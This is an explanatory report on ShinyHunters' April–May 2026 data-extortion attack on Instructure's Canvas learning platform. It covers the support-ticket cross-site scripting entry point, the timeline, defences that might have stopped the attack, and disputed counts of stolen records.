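# The ShinyHunters attack on the Canvas learning platform, spring 2026

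## Canvas, ShinyHunters and the attack in outline

In April and May 2026 the criminal group ShinyHunters twice broke into Canvas, the online platform that thousands of schools and universities use to run their courses. In the first intrusion, in late April, the hackers copied names, email addresses, student ID numbers and private messages. Instructure, the Utah company that makes and hosts Canvas, disclosed the incident on 1 May. On 6 May it said that the platform was fully operational and that it saw no sign of intruders. The next day students trying to log in found a ransom note, and Instructure took Canvas offline while many universities were holding final exams. The platform was fully back by 9 May. On 11 May the company announced an agreement with the hackers, who had returned the data and supplied logs meant to show that they had destroyed their copies.

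### A service that thousands of schools share

Canvas is a learning management system, the software a school uses to run its courses. Teachers use it to upload readings and lecture materials, set and mark assignments and quizzes, and post grades. Students use it to get the materials, hand in work and write to their teachers. Many final exams also depend on it. *One Step Forward, One Step Back* (2026), an issue of the education technology newsletter On EdTech, listed the University of Illinois, the University of Chicago and Arizona State University among the schools cancelling or delaying finals. When Canvas is down, a school also loses one of its usual channels for telling students what to do.

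Two graduate students founded Instructure in 2008. The investment firm Thoma Bravo bought it in 2020, returned it to the stock market a year later, and sold its majority stake in November 2024 to funds run by two other investors, KKR and Dragoneer. That deal valued the company at about $4.8 billion and took it off the New York Stock Exchange (Thoma Bravo, 2024), so Instructure was a private company at the time of the attack.

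The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) said in a letter to Instructure's chief executive, Steve Daly, that more than 8,000 institutions use Canvas and that, according to the company, it has more than 30 million active users worldwide. The Senate HELP Committee (2026), which handles education, called it the most widely used system of its kind. About 41% of higher education institutions in North America use it.

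Instructure publishes the core code of Canvas, and a school with enough technical staff could run its own copy. But the company sells Canvas as a hosted service, which it runs on schools' behalf and they reach through a web browser. Schools using the service don't have to maintain servers, but thousands of them depend on the same code, the same support staff and the same decision about when to shut it down. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *ShinyHunters Compromise of Canvas LMS* (2026) called the compromise a "one-to-many attack".

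In April the hackers hijacked the login of one customer service employee at Instructure, whose access let them request data belonging to many schools. In May they put their note on roughly 300 accounts, according to On EdTech's *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response*, which reported on a webinar Instructure held for its customers. The outage was far wider than the defacement because Instructure, unsure how far the hackers had got, shut down the platform for everyone. Arizona State University, which had nothing it could patch, correctly told its students that the incident did not involve any system the university managed.

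Both intrusions began in Free-For-Teacher, the free version of Canvas that individual teachers could use without a school contract. A school that paid for Canvas and managed its own passwords well could therefore still lose data through a part of the service it had never used.

### Who ShinyHunters are

Some accounts date the start of ShinyHunters to 2019 and others, such as the law firm Reed Smith's, to 2020. The name probably comes from Pokémon, where players hunt for rare "shiny" variants of the creatures. In its early years the group stole user databases and leaked or sold them. It put the database of the social app Wishbone online in 2020 and offered data on 70 million AT&T subscribers for sale in 2021. It later turned mainly to extorting the companies it stole from.

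ShinyHunters also moved up the supply chain, looking for companies that serve many other organisations, according to Reed Smith. The law firm attributed to the group the 2024 campaign against customers of the cloud storage firm Snowflake, which compromised about 165 organisations. In 2025 the group targeted customers of Salesforce, whose software holds other companies' customer records. Journalist Brian Krebs's news site, KrebsOnSecurity, put the number of stolen records at more than a billion, while the group claimed 1.5 billion from 760 companies, according to Techzine. Canvas, which also serves many organisations, fits this pattern. By autumn 2026 the FBI had linked ShinyHunters to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in extortion payments, according to *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026).

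The technique most associated with the group is voice phishing, which means phoning an employee and talking them into giving up access. In February 2026 a native Dutch speaker called Odido, the largest mobile operator in the Netherlands, and persuaded an employee to log in at a fake website. The hackers used that login to take data on more than 6.2 million people, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026). Two months later a similar call gave them an employee's single sign-on account at the home security firm ADT, and through it ADT's Salesforce records. According to Instructure, the hackers got into Canvas by hiding code in a support ticket and waiting for someone to open it, rather than by phoning an employee.

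It is hard to say how many people are behind the ShinyHunters name. In January 2026 Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, described several separate clusters of hackers working under it. Since 2025 some of them have also appeared as Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a collective that claims to have members from ShinyHunters, Scattered Spider and Lapsus$. California's bulletin treats ShinyHunters and Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters as one group, but the evidence is less clear. Outsiders also use the ShinyHunters name. In April 2026 someone claiming to be ShinyHunters breached the web company Vercel, and the group's usual leadership denied involvement.

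Instructure avoided naming its attackers in public. Its *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026) for schools referred only to "a cybercriminal organization" and confirmed that the same actor was behind both intrusions. The note of 7 May carried the ShinyHunters name, and the group had claimed the April theft on its leak site, the website where it lists victims. Together, these are good evidence that the attackers operated under the ShinyHunters name, but much weaker evidence of which individuals were involved.

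Some suspected members of ShinyHunters are Western and at least one is a teenager, but these are not the same people, so the picture of the group as a gang of Western teenagers is half right at best. Reed Smith wrote of a few core members believed to be in Canada and France. The French connection is well established. A US court sentenced the French programmer Sébastien Raoult to three years in prison in January 2024, though prosecutors did not consider him a major player, and French authorities announced four more arrests in June 2025. In September 2026, Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man whom the FBI's director called an alleged leader, according to KSL's *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention*. The teenager is a suspected leader known as "Rey", who lives in Amman, Jordan, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off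 Prior to Arrests* (2026). Those caught may not be typical of the group, because police have had most success with the people who were easiest to catch.

### The Salesforce breach of September 2025

Hackers had already breached Instructure in September 2025, during the wave of attacks on Salesforce customers, by tricking their way into the system where the company kept its business contacts. ShinyHunters took credit. Instructure told customers that the intruders had not reached any of its products or product data, and that most of what they saw was already public, such as business names and contact details.

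A sample of the data appeared on 3 October 2025 under the name Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. The breach-tracking service DataBreach indexed it. Its entry, *Instructure (Partial) Breach* (2025), lists full names, job titles and organisations but leaves the birth date and gender fields empty, which matches the company's description.

The 2025 breach could have helped the attackers in 2026, because a list of people who deal with Instructure on behalf of colleges would help a caller impersonate one of them. But the April intrusion, as Instructure described it, needed only a free account and a support ticket. Dipan Mann, who runs the security firm Cloudskope, claimed a much stronger link in comments quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026) on the day of the ransom note. Mann counted at least three ShinyHunters breaches of Instructure in eight months, and argued that data from the University of Pennsylvania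 had leaked in 2025 partly through Canvas access. Mann called that episode the "proof of concept" for the 2026 attack. This is an outsider's inference, and Instructure's statement on the 2025 breach describes no access to Canvas.

The narrower complaint is easier to defend. On EdTech pointed out that Instructure's webinar covered the April and May intrusions in detail but left out September 2025, so a customer who had not followed the news would not have learned that the same group kept coming back. Techzine notes that when ShinyHunters listed Instructure on its leak site, it also alleged a breach of the company's Salesforce system, which makes the two incidents easy to confuse.

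### Data extortion, not ransomware

Much of the coverage called the attack ransomware. Strictly speaking, ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and makes them unusable until the victim pays for the key. In data extortion, the attackers instead copy the data, leave the original in place and demand money not to publish the copy.

An organisation with good backups can recover from encryption without paying, but backups don't help once someone else has a copy of the data. A victim who pays for a decryption key soon learns whether it works, but one who pays attackers not to publish stolen data has to keep trusting them.

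The attack on Canvas was data extortion, the term KrebsOnSecurity used on the day. ShinyHunters threatened to leak the data unless it was paid, setting a deadline of 6 May and then one of 12 May. In a note on the login pages, the group told schools they could negotiate their own payments to keep their data private, whatever Instructure decided. Neither Instructure's accounts nor the note describes encrypted files.

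Instructure itself took Canvas offline. By the company's account, it detected the second attack and stopped it about ten minutes after it began, then put Canvas into maintenance mode while it checked that the hackers were out. It is therefore wrong to say that the hackers demanded crypto payments to unlock the system, though the mistake is easy to make because Canvas showed a ransom note and then went offline.

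The order of events supports this, since Canvas was fully back on 9 May and Instructure announced the agreement on 11 May. Talks may have started earlier, however. KrebsOnSecurity reported on 7 May that Instructure had disappeared from the group's leak site, which usually means that a victim has paid or agreed to negotiate. Even so, the terms that Instructure published cover the return of data, its destruction and an end to extortion, but do not mention restoring the service. Claims Journal's *Canvas Parent Reaches Deal With Hackers Behind Recent Breach* (2026) reported that a representative of the group gave Reuters a similar account, saying that the data was gone and that the group would not pursue the company or its customers for payment. Instructure did not say whether it had paid.

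Official and professional bodies also used "ransomware" loosely. *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the US Education Department's Federal Student Aid office, applied the word to the group while describing defacement and ransom demands. *How Higher Education Is Responding to the Canvas LMS Incident* (2026), in EDUCAUSE Review, the magazine of the association of university IT professionals, referred to a "ransomware incident". Both seem to use the word for any cyberattack with a ransom demand. In the literal sense, ransomware involves encryption, which nobody has described in this attack.

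### The dates

The fullest account of the first intrusion comes from Instructure's webinar of 18 and 19 May. The hackers filed a support ticket containing hidden code on 22 April. The code ran on 25 April, when a customer service employee opened the ticket, and it had that employee's permissions. The hackers stole the data between 28 and 30 April. Instructure noticed them on 29 April, about four days after they got in, when the theft was already under way.

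The public learned of the attack in stages. Pingoru, a service that tracks outages, reproduces Instructure's status notices in *Instructure incident* (2026). In the earliest notice, posted on the evening of 30 April, Utah time, the company reported trouble with tools that rely on API keys, the credentials other programs use to request data from Canvas, but did not mention an attack. Instructure disclosed a "cybersecurity incident" the following afternoon. ShinyHunters claimed responsibility on Sunday 3 May, according to The Record's *Educational company Instructure reports cyber incident*.

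| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Hackers file a support ticket with hidden code | Instructure's webinar, via On EdTech |
| 25 April | **Entry:** an employee opens the ticket and the code runs | Instructure's webinar, via On EdTech |
| 28–30 April | **Theft:** hackers copy data through Canvas's APIs | Instructure's webinar, via On EdTech |
| 29 April | **Detection:** Instructure notices, and cuts off access by 30 April | Instructure; webinar |
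| 30 April | Instructure warns of disruption to tools that use API keys | Status page, via Pingoru |
| 1 May | **Disclosure:** Instructure announces a cybersecurity incident | Status page, via Pingoru |
| 2 May | Instructure says it believes the incident is contained | Status page, via Pingoru |
| 3 May | ShinyHunters claims 3.6 terabytes of data from more than 9,000 schools | Hackers' claim, via The Record |
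| 6 May | Instructure declares Canvas fully operational; the hackers' first deadline falls | Status page, via Pingoru; KrebsOnSecurity |
| 7 May | Hackers use a second flaw to post the ransom note; Instructure takes Canvas offline | Instructure |
| 8 May | Instructure reports Canvas working again and suspends Free-For-Teacher | Instructure, via KrebsOnSecurity |
| 9 May | Canvas is fully back online | Instructure |
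| 11 May | Instructure announces the agreement; a House committee asks for a briefing | Instructure; House Committee on Homeland Security |
| 12 May | The hackers' extended deadline falls; a Senate committee writes to Instructure | KrebsOnSecurity; Senate HELP Committee |
| 13 May | A San Diego resident files a proposed class action against Instructure | Court filing |

Several otherwise careful sources get these dates wrong. The House committee wrote that the group reportedly first struck on 1 May, which was the day of disclosure. Reed Smith dated the break-in to 30 April, when Instructure was already closing the hackers' access. SecurityWeek's *Edtech Firm Instructure Discloses Data Breach Amid Hacker Leak Threats* gave 30 April as the date of disclosure, but only the notice about API keys came out that day. The Utah System of Higher Education's *Instructure Data Incident Public Notice*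 (2026), which relied on what Instructure had told its customers, dates the incident to 25–30 April and its discovery to 29 April, which matches the webinar.

According to KrebsOnSecurity, Instructure told customers that it had notified the affected institutions on 6 May, but On EdTech's *Instructure Is Risking the Trust That Built Canvas* gives the date as 5 May. Either way, schools had at most two days between learning that their own data was involved and seeing the ransom note.

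## How the data was stolen in April

Instructure disclosed the attack on 1 May but did not explain in any detail how the hackers had got in until 18 May, in a webinar for customers' technical staff called *Technical Deep Dive on Recent Security Incident*. It ran the webinar three times over two days. The speakers were Instructure's chief architect, Zach Pendleton, its chief information security officer, Steve Proud, and James Perry, who heads incident response at CrowdStrike, the security firm investigating the attack for Instructure. The fullest public account of the session comes from the newsletter On EdTech, which described about 25 minutes of prepared answers to questions chosen in advance. Most of what is known about April is therefore Instructure's own version of events, as reported by On EdTech.

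### From the support ticket to the theft

The support ticket of 22 April contained what Instructure called "a linked file with hidden code". According to the security specialist Helme (2026), the ticket came from a Free-For-Teacher account, which anyone could open without proving that they worked at a school. When a customer service employee opened the ticket on 25 April, the code ran in that employee's logged-in Canvas session. The attackers began taking data through Canvas's APIs three days later.

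It isn't clear what happened between 25 and 28 April. Code in a web page normally stops running when the user closes the page, so the hackers probably needed longer-lasting access. They may have created an access token, a credential that lets a program use an API in someone's name even when that person is away. One of the fixes Instructure listed in the webinar was to stop code in a web page from generating these tokens. That would make sense if the hackers had done this, but On EdTech's account doesn't say whether they did.

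Instructure noticed the intruders on 29 April, about a day after they started copying data. According to the webinar, the theft ended on 30 April, so the hackers may have kept copying for some hours after the company noticed them. In its fact sheet for schools, Instructure confirms that they took data before they lost access, but doesn't say how much they took after it noticed them.

Two universities give dates that seem to conflict with this timeline. The University of Canberra's *Australia-wide Canvas learning management platform breach* (2026) reported, citing Instructure's advice, that the company "first became aware" of the incident on 25 April and detected the hackers on 29 April. If that were right, Instructure would have known for three days before any data left, a much worse failure than slow detection. More likely, someone confused the day the hackers got in with the day the company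 found out. The university's statement also contains a clear date error, referring to "Saturday 4 May 2026", which was a Monday.

There is another, smaller conflict over dates. According to the University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026), the messages involved date from 2019 to May 2026, although the theft supposedly ended in April. The time difference may explain this. Melbourne was then 16 hours ahead of Utah, so a message sent there on the morning of 1 May would count as 30 April at Instructure's headquarters. The university may also have used the month in which it heard about the attack.

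### How stored cross-site scripting works

A web page contains code as well as text and pictures. When a browser loads a Canvas page, it runs the page's code as if Canvas had put it there. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets their own code into the page. In stored XSS, the attacker saves the code on the website itself, for example in a comment or an uploaded file, and the site delivers it to anyone who opens that comment or file.

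Suppose a library website lets visitors post book reviews, and one visitor instead submits a line of code that turns the page green. A well-built site would display the line as ordinary text. A site with this flaw would send it out as part of the page's code, and every later visitor would see a green page. The person who submitted it could do this without breaking into anyone's computer or learning anyone's password.

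Suppose the librarian reads the reviews while logged in to an account that can open every borrower's record. Different code in the same review could request those records. The library's server would send them, because the request would come from the librarian's browser and look like one the librarian had made.

The hackers needed no password because their hidden code could use an employee's existing login. After someone logs in, a website gives the browser a temporary credential, usually a small piece of data called a cookie, and the browser attaches it to each later request. Hidden code in the page can send requests that carry the cookie without reading it. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, doesn't block these requests if the employee has already passed the check.

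Instructure's description of the stolen data is consistent with this. An attack through a logged-in browser wouldn't require a password, and the company reported no evidence that the hackers had taken passwords, according to Campus Alert Archive, an unofficial collection of notices about the incident. That doesn't prove they took none. On EdTech noted that "no evidence" was the most repeated phrase in the webinar and that it reassured customers more than the facts quite justified.

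A flaw of this kind is particularly dangerous in a support tool, because anyone can write to a help desk and its staff have to open what arrives. Support staff also tend to have wide powers, because they may need to look into a problem at any customer. *What Can We Infer from Canvas's Technical Deep Dive?*, an essay by a self-described non-expert in security, compares the support employee to a receptionist with a master key to every school in a district. Visitors leave notes in a suggestion box, and when the receptionist reads one, the key automatically carries out the note's instructions.

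The master key is an inference. Helme makes the same inference and notes that Instructure hasn't publicly described how far the employee's access reached. But the hackers probably couldn't have used one employee's session to take data from thousands of schools unless that session, or something they obtained through it, gave access to all of them.

Less is known about the file. Canvas had a filter for removing dangerous code from text that users type, and Helme suspects that the hackers used a file to get around it. The file could have been a web page, an SVG image (a picture format that can contain code), or a link or document that the support tool opened to show a preview. Helme says these are guesses. The answer matters to other companies because each possibility needs a different fix.

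### Defences that could have broken the chain

The hackers had to get their code into the ticket, run it in the employee's browser, reach other schools' data and copy it without quickly setting off an alarm. A defence at any of these steps could have prevented the theft or made it much smaller.

The most direct defence is to clean what users submit, by removing any code or converting it into harmless text. Instructure said in the webinar that it had fixed the XSS flaws and consolidated its cleaning of user input. But Canvas accepts content in many places, and attackers need only one that is unprotected. After the first repair, the hackers came back on 7 May through a second flaw, in the discussion feature, which Proud said let them "sidestep our earlier fix". On EdTech argued that Instructure had probably patched the flaw it found without searching properly for others like it.

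Instructure was also extending its web application firewall, which blocks traffic resembling known attacks, to all its live systems, but the work was unfinished in May. Some rules that block cross-site scripting also break legitimate tools that schools connect to Canvas, so the company couldn't simply turn on every rule.

Another approach is to open users' files where any code that gets through can do little harm. Browsers normally prevent code from one web address from using a login at another. Helme therefore recommends showing attachments from a separate address that has no access to staff logins, as Google Docs and GitHub do. The list of Instructure's fixes published by On EdTech doesn't include this.

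It doesn't include a content security policy either, which is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to tell the browser which code it may run. Under a strict policy, the site labels its own code with a random value that changes each time the page loads. Code that an attacker saved earlier can't have the right value, so the browser refuses to run it. Helme thinks such a policy on the support tool could very plausibly have stopped the attack on 25 April, before the hackers gained anything. The browser could also have reported the blocked code to Instructure the same day.

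Helme's company, Report URI, sells a service that collects these reports, so Helme has a commercial interest in the argument. The mechanism is sound, but a policy protects only the pages that carry it, and would have done nothing if the file had opened as a separate page without one. Helme acknowledges that it also wouldn't have flagged the theft itself, because the hackers' requests went to Canvas's own APIs. Nobody has said publicly whether the support tool already had any policy.

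Narrower staff permissions would have limited the damage even with the code running. An employee answering a question from a free account has no obvious need for a university's enrolment lists. *What Can We Infer from Canvas's Technical Deep Dive?* recommends limiting each employee's access to a particular school, case, purpose and time, and separating permission to read a ticket from permission to request customer data. These limits would slow some support work, which is one reason companies give staff broad access.

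Proud said that Instructure would bring back Free-For-Teacher in a "secure limited capacity", without its administrative and support functions. (An earlier advisory from OT-ISAC (2026), a group that shares information on cyber threats, had said that the programme was permanently shut down.) Removing the support function closes the route the hackers used in April, but it doesn't reduce what someone could access by hijacking an employee's account another way.

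Reauthentication deals with that problem more directly. Instructure added more multi-factor checks and a system built on the identity service Okta that makes staff verify their identity again before they open customer accounts. Hidden code can send requests from an employee's browser, but it can't easily produce a passcode from their phone. It could still act after the employee passes the check, so the protection depends on how long each approval lasts and how much it covers. A token generated earlier might bypass the check, so it made sense to block token generation as well.

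The last chance to limit the theft was to notice the copying and slow it down. If the hackers' figure of 3.65 terabytes is right, they copied an average of at least 14 megabytes per second, even if they ran nonstop for three full days. An ordinary internet connection could easily handle that rate, but it is far more than a support employee should need. A cap on how much data one account could request might have limited the theft to a few schools instead of thousands.

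Instructure installed CrowdStrike's Falcon monitoring software across Canvas and set up alerts for the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, but it did not report adding such a cap. It credits monitoring added after the first intrusion with catching the second within about ten minutes. This is encouraging, though a ransom note on hundreds of login pages is much easier to notice than a stream of data requests from a staff account.

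Instructure also reissued some application keys that the hackers might have seen. It did this on 2 May, according to Security Boulevard's *ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility for Breach of EdTech Company Instructure* (2026), so schools had to authorise some of their connected tools again. Its notice of 6 May, which Pingoru reproduces, advised customers to require multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts, review who had administrator access and replace API keys where applicable. The advice was reasonable, but following it earlier wouldn't have prevented the April theft, because the hackers got in through an Instructure employee's account.

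Replacing some of the keys was probably unnecessary. Outside tools connect to Canvas through a standard called Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI). In the older version 1.1, Canvas and the tool share a secret, so a breach on either side can expose it. Version 1.3 uses pairs of public and private keys, so the tool's maker generally doesn't need to replace anything after a breach at Canvas. On EdTech reported that Instructure's general security advice didn't make this distinction, and that toolmakers spent weeks explaining it to worried schools.

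It is also unclear whether Instructure replaced its partners' keys as a precaution or because it had evidence that the hackers had seen the keys. Perry said CrowdStrike had found no sign that the hackers had moved from Canvas into other Instructure products. On EdTech pointed out that this doesn't show whether they could have reached other companies' tools through Canvas.

### The rival accounts: export tools and Salesforce

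Before the webinar, there was little evidence of what had happened beyond the hackers' claims and the group's record. The hackers said they had used Canvas's own data export tools. Daily Security Review's *ShinyHunters Claims 280 Million Canvas Records Lifted from Instructure* (2026) described these as export APIs and "provisioning reports", which administrators use to list users and enrolments, and contrasted their use with exploiting a software flaw. CPO Magazine (2026) gave a longer list that included "DAP queries". DAP is Instructure's Data Access Platform, which lets customers request large amounts of Canvas data at once.

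Most of this is compatible with the webinar, since the support ticket explains how the hackers obtained an employee's powers, and the export tools would explain what they did with them. Instructure has confirmed that the hackers used Canvas's APIs. But the attack can no longer be contrasted with one that exploits a software flaw, because Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) says that someone exploited a vulnerability involving support tickets in Free-For-Teacher.

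Later notices to schools give the hackers' version some further support. In July Instructure sent schools separate notices about unauthorised access to "user provisioning data", such as names and email addresses, and to messages. Portland State University's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that the hackers had reached the university's messages but not its provisioning data. So the hackers didn't copy one complete database for every school. They seem to have collected different kinds of data through different requests, as they would have if they were running reports.

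The evidence that the hackers used DAP is weaker. According to Security Boulevard, Canvas Data 2, the bulk data service that customers query through DAP, was unavailable after the theft until Instructure restored it on 3 May. The company might have taken the service down because the hackers had used it, or simply as a precaution.

The idea that the hackers got in through Salesforce fits the April evidence much less well. It was reasonable at first because ShinyHunters had breached Instructure's Salesforce system in September 2025 and had attacked many other companies in the same way. On 1 May the security firm Rescana (2026) discussed the new incident alongside the 2025 breach, but noted that Instructure had disclosed no technical details. A week later the California Cybersecurity Integration Center warned of phone calls to help desks and of complex cloud services that are easy to misconfigure,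 and advised organisations to replace their Salesforce tokens immediately.

California's bulletin doesn't mention a support ticket. Its section on methods describes how ShinyHunters usually worked in 2026, though readers could easily mistake it for an account of the Canvas attack. It says the group looks for misconfigured services, but not that Instructure had misconfigured anything. The bulletin's warning to watch for sudden increases in requests to the API for Canvas messages does match what Instructure later described.

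A Salesforce breach would also be a poor explanation for what the hackers took. In 2025 they took business contacts from Instructure's Salesforce system, but in April they took messages between Canvas users. ShinyHunters alleged a further Salesforce breach on its leak site, and that may have happened too, but it would be a separate theft. SecureWorld's *ShinyHunters Hits Canvas Again* rightly treats the 2025 and 2026 breaches as attacks by different routes.

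Other early descriptions were vague or partly right. *What Is the Instructure Canvas Breach* (2026), by the security company Trend Micro, described an apparent "backend compromise", meaning a break-in to the systems behind the website. The data did come from those systems, but the hackers reached it through an employee's browser. The news site BleepingComputer was more accurate a week before the webinar. According to a summary by the security firm GajShield, BleepingComputer reported that several XSS flaws in features for user content had given attackers access to administrators' sessions.

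### The missing forensic report

On 11 May Instructure's chief executive, Steve Daly, apologised for the company's poor communication and promised to share a summary of the forensic report as soon as it was ready. In that day's update, Instructure also said it intended to publish details of the root cause to help other education companies defend themselves.

Some customers had already received more information than the public. Internet2, a technology consortium that arranges Canvas contracts for American universities, obtained an interim fact sheet from CrowdStrike after an emergency meeting with Instructure on 8 May. Internet2's *Ongoing Instructure Security Incident and NET+ Support* (2026) describes the fact sheet as available only to institutions that subscribe to Canvas through the consortium. Later that month, Instructure sent customers technical information about the types of data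 involved, but Portland State University said this added nothing meaningful about the data or the affected records.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach* (2026) reported on 26 June that Instructure was preparing to share its findings the following week. The article was mainly about a review by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the cost of cyberattacks. The review recommended that companies give customers enough technical detail to assess their own exposure and investigate for themselves.

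Instructure does not appear to have published the forensic summary since then, though it may have given one to customers privately. A public version could also be easy to miss, because the company tells search engines not to list its incident page, as On EdTech discovered in May.

Without the report, other companies can check whether their support tools run code from strangers, but they can't check for the particular mistake Instructure made. They don't know what kind of file the hackers sent, how the support tool opened it, or whether the hackers created a token to keep their access. Instructure also hasn't said what led to the hackers' discovery on 29 April, which is probably the most useful detail for a company trying to catch the same attack sooner.

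## What was taken, and from whom

Instructure has told schools what kinds of data the hackers took, but it does not appear to have published a total number of people or institutions affected. The best-known figures come from ShinyHunters, which had a reason to exaggerate the theft while it was demanding money. Schools and regulators have since published their own findings, usually for a single institution or country. These confirm that the hackers took private messages and a great many people's account details, but also that some institutions that thought they were victims in May had lost no data.

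### What the hackers claimed

The group claimed to have 3.65 terabytes of data on 275 million students, teachers and other staff, including "several billions of private messages", according to Information Age's *Australian unis reassure victims after major hack*. It also gave BleepingComputer a list of 8,809 institutions, with tens of thousands to several million records for each. Engadget's *Instructure hackers claim they stole data from nearly 9,000 schools* put the total at 280 million records, while Techzine's *ShinyHunters claims Instructure breach, data from 275M users stolen* also mentioned 240 million records and almost 15,000 institutions. One person can have several records, so the totals for people and records needn't match. The gap between 8,809 and almost 15,000 institutions is harder to explain, though it may depend on whether a school district counts as one institution or many.

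The hackers' figures are compatible with one another if the stolen data was mostly text. Dividing 3.65 terabytes by 275 million people gives about 13 kilobytes each, enough for roughly 2,000 words of plain text. If "several billions" meant three billion, and messages made up nearly all the data, each message would average about 1.2 kilobytes, enough for a short paragraph and the names of the sender and recipient. A phone photo of one page of homework often takes up more than a megabyte, over 75 times the average per person. The hackers may have compressed the data, so that it holds more than its size suggests, but there would still be little room for the essays, scans and recordings that students upload.

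The number of people is harder to believe, since 275 million is about nine times Canvas's 30 million active users.

Former students could explain much of the difference if schools keep old accounts. If Canvas had had 30 million active users for ten years and each stayed for three years, about ten million new people would have joined every year, for a total of roughly 130 million. Canvas was smaller in its early years, so the real total would probably be lower, and more than half of the 275 million would still need another explanation.

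Some of the rest may be parents, whom the law firm McDonald Hopkins lists among the usual users in *The Instructure Canvas incident*. Others may be test accounts, or people with one account from school and another from university. According to Reed Smith, TechCrunch reported that the hackers had stolen 231 million unique email addresses. If so, repeated entries for the same address can't explain most of the gap, although people with several addresses could explain some of it. The claimed 275 million more plausibly counts accounts than people, but all of this is inference, since Instructure hasn't explained the difference.

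### What Instructure confirmed

By 2 May Instructure had confirmed that the data included names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages between users, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Canvas owner confirms cybersecurity incident*. A later list from Federal Student Aid also includes usernames, course names and enrolment information (who is taking which course). KrebsOnSecurity reported that the hackers also claimed to have phone numbers, but Instructure has not confirmed this.

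Instructure says that the hackers did not take coursework, and that it has found no evidence that they took passwords, dates of birth, government identifiers or financial information. On 8 May, nine days after Instructure noticed the intruders, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center went further and listed passwords, government IDs and financial data as "Verified Safe", although nobody had verified much by then. The findings that schools and regulators have published since then don't contradict Instructure.

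These assurances also cover only account information, not messages between users. Canvas may have no field for a student's passport number, but the student could still have typed it into a message. Federal Student Aid warned that some messages "may incidentally include" information that identifies people.

The stolen data varied by school. Portland State University lost only messages. In May, the University of Amsterdam's *Update on the data breach at the Canvas provider* (2026) listed names, email addresses and possibly ID numbers, but no messages, for seven Dutch universities. A school that calls itself "affected" may have lost names, several years of messages, or both. Some used the word before they knew whether they had lost anything. Tasmania's education department said it was affected but had not been told whether the hackers had any Tasmanian data, according to Information Age.

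All these figures concern the April theft. According to Instructure's fact sheet for schools, the hackers took no more data when they returned on 7 May.

### How the counts changed on review

In Hong Kong, the count of affected institutions later fell, while the count of affected people rose. Seven institutions notified the city's privacy regulator, the PCPD, in early May. Yu's *Data of 72,571 Hongkongers leaked in Canvas hack* reported the first public count of people affected, 72,571. In August, the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Publishes Investigation Findings on the Data Breach Incident* (2026) concluded that the attack had affected only four of the seven institutions. The regulator found nothing to suggest that the Polytechnic University, the Hong Kong Art School or Hong Kong Education City had lost data.

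Yet three of those four institutions alone had lost the account details of 153,886 people, more than twice the first figure: 146,969 at City University, 4,584 at the Academy for Performing Arts and 2,333 at the Institute of Construction. The fourth, the University of Science and Technology, had apparently lost messages, but Instructure was still checking this in August, and the regulator did not say how many people were affected.

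City University's figure changed the most. The Standard reported in May that the breach affected about 28,000 of the university's students, but the final count, which includes staff, is five times as high. The PCPD doesn't explain the increase, but the university can't have anywhere near 119,000 employees, so former students probably make up most of the difference. The earliest of the four institutions to adopt Canvas did so in 2014, which would leave plenty of time for old accounts to accumulate. This is the best available support for the idea that old accounts inflated the worldwide total, though it comes from only one university.

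The PCPD, citing Instructure, also reports that the hackers behind the April theft obtained an authorisation token, which would explain how they kept their access after 25 April.

The most widely reported number for the Netherlands was 44 institutions. According to NL Times' *Canvas hack* (2026), it came from the hackers' list, which the Dutch broadcaster BNR had seen. *Student data of millions stolen in Canvas hack*, in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine Cursor, gave an early count of at least nine. The University of Amsterdam's figure of seven covers only universities, while the hackers' list also included secondary schools and universities of applied sciences, so the lower figure doesn't show that the other 37 institutions were unaffected.

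Even so, the list is poor evidence about any particular school. It included The Hague University of Applied Sciences, which does not use Canvas for its teaching, according to its *Data breach at Canvas provider Instructure* (2026). It also included Breda University of Applied Sciences, which had used Canvas only for small courses outside the regular curriculum between 2017 and 2019. Its *Data breach at Canvas* concludes from this that the attack had no effect on current or former students and staff. That may be too confident, because accounts from those courses could still have existed in April 2026. The list also names slightly more institutions than the 8,000 or so that use Canvas worldwide. The hackers may have listed every institution they could find in the system, including former customers, whether or not they had copied its data.

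Several universities in the United States learned from Instructure's review that their data was not involved. The University of Puget Sound told its staff and students on 12 May that it was among more than 8,000 affected institutions. On 17 June, its chief information officer reported that Instructure had finished its review and that the university's data was not involved (Chavez, 2026). Instructure gave Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York the same answer, according to the institute's *Update on Instructure/Canvas Security Incident*.

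California's bulletin of 8 May counted the vast majority of the state's school and higher education systems among the victims. By the end of the month Instructure had told San José State University that the hackers had not taken the university's data, though *Canvas Update, May 27, 2026* (Del Casino and Wessells, 2026) said the company still had to provide further confirmation. Instructure may at first have warned every school whose data the hackers could have reached, and only later worked out what they had copied. That would explain the reversals and would have been a sensible way to warn people quickly.

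The University of Michigan learned in May that its data was involved but was still waiting to find out which data, according to its *Instructure (Canvas) Cybersecurity Event*.

In a June review, the Cyber Monitoring Centre counted about 160 affected higher education institutions in Britain. *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (Scroxton, 2026) reported that the harm appeared limited. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the centre found no evidence that the hackers had moved from Canvas into the institutions' other systems. It did not place the attack in even the lowest category of its five-point scale, which requires £10 million in losses or an effect on more than 0.01% of British organisations.

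The centre mainly measured financial cost, most of which came from responding to the breach and managing risk rather than from a long interruption. Its verdict therefore reflects little of what the theft might mean for a student whose private messages the hackers copied. The count of 160 came out a month before Instructure sent its July notices, so it may have been too high, as the early American and Hong Kong lists were.

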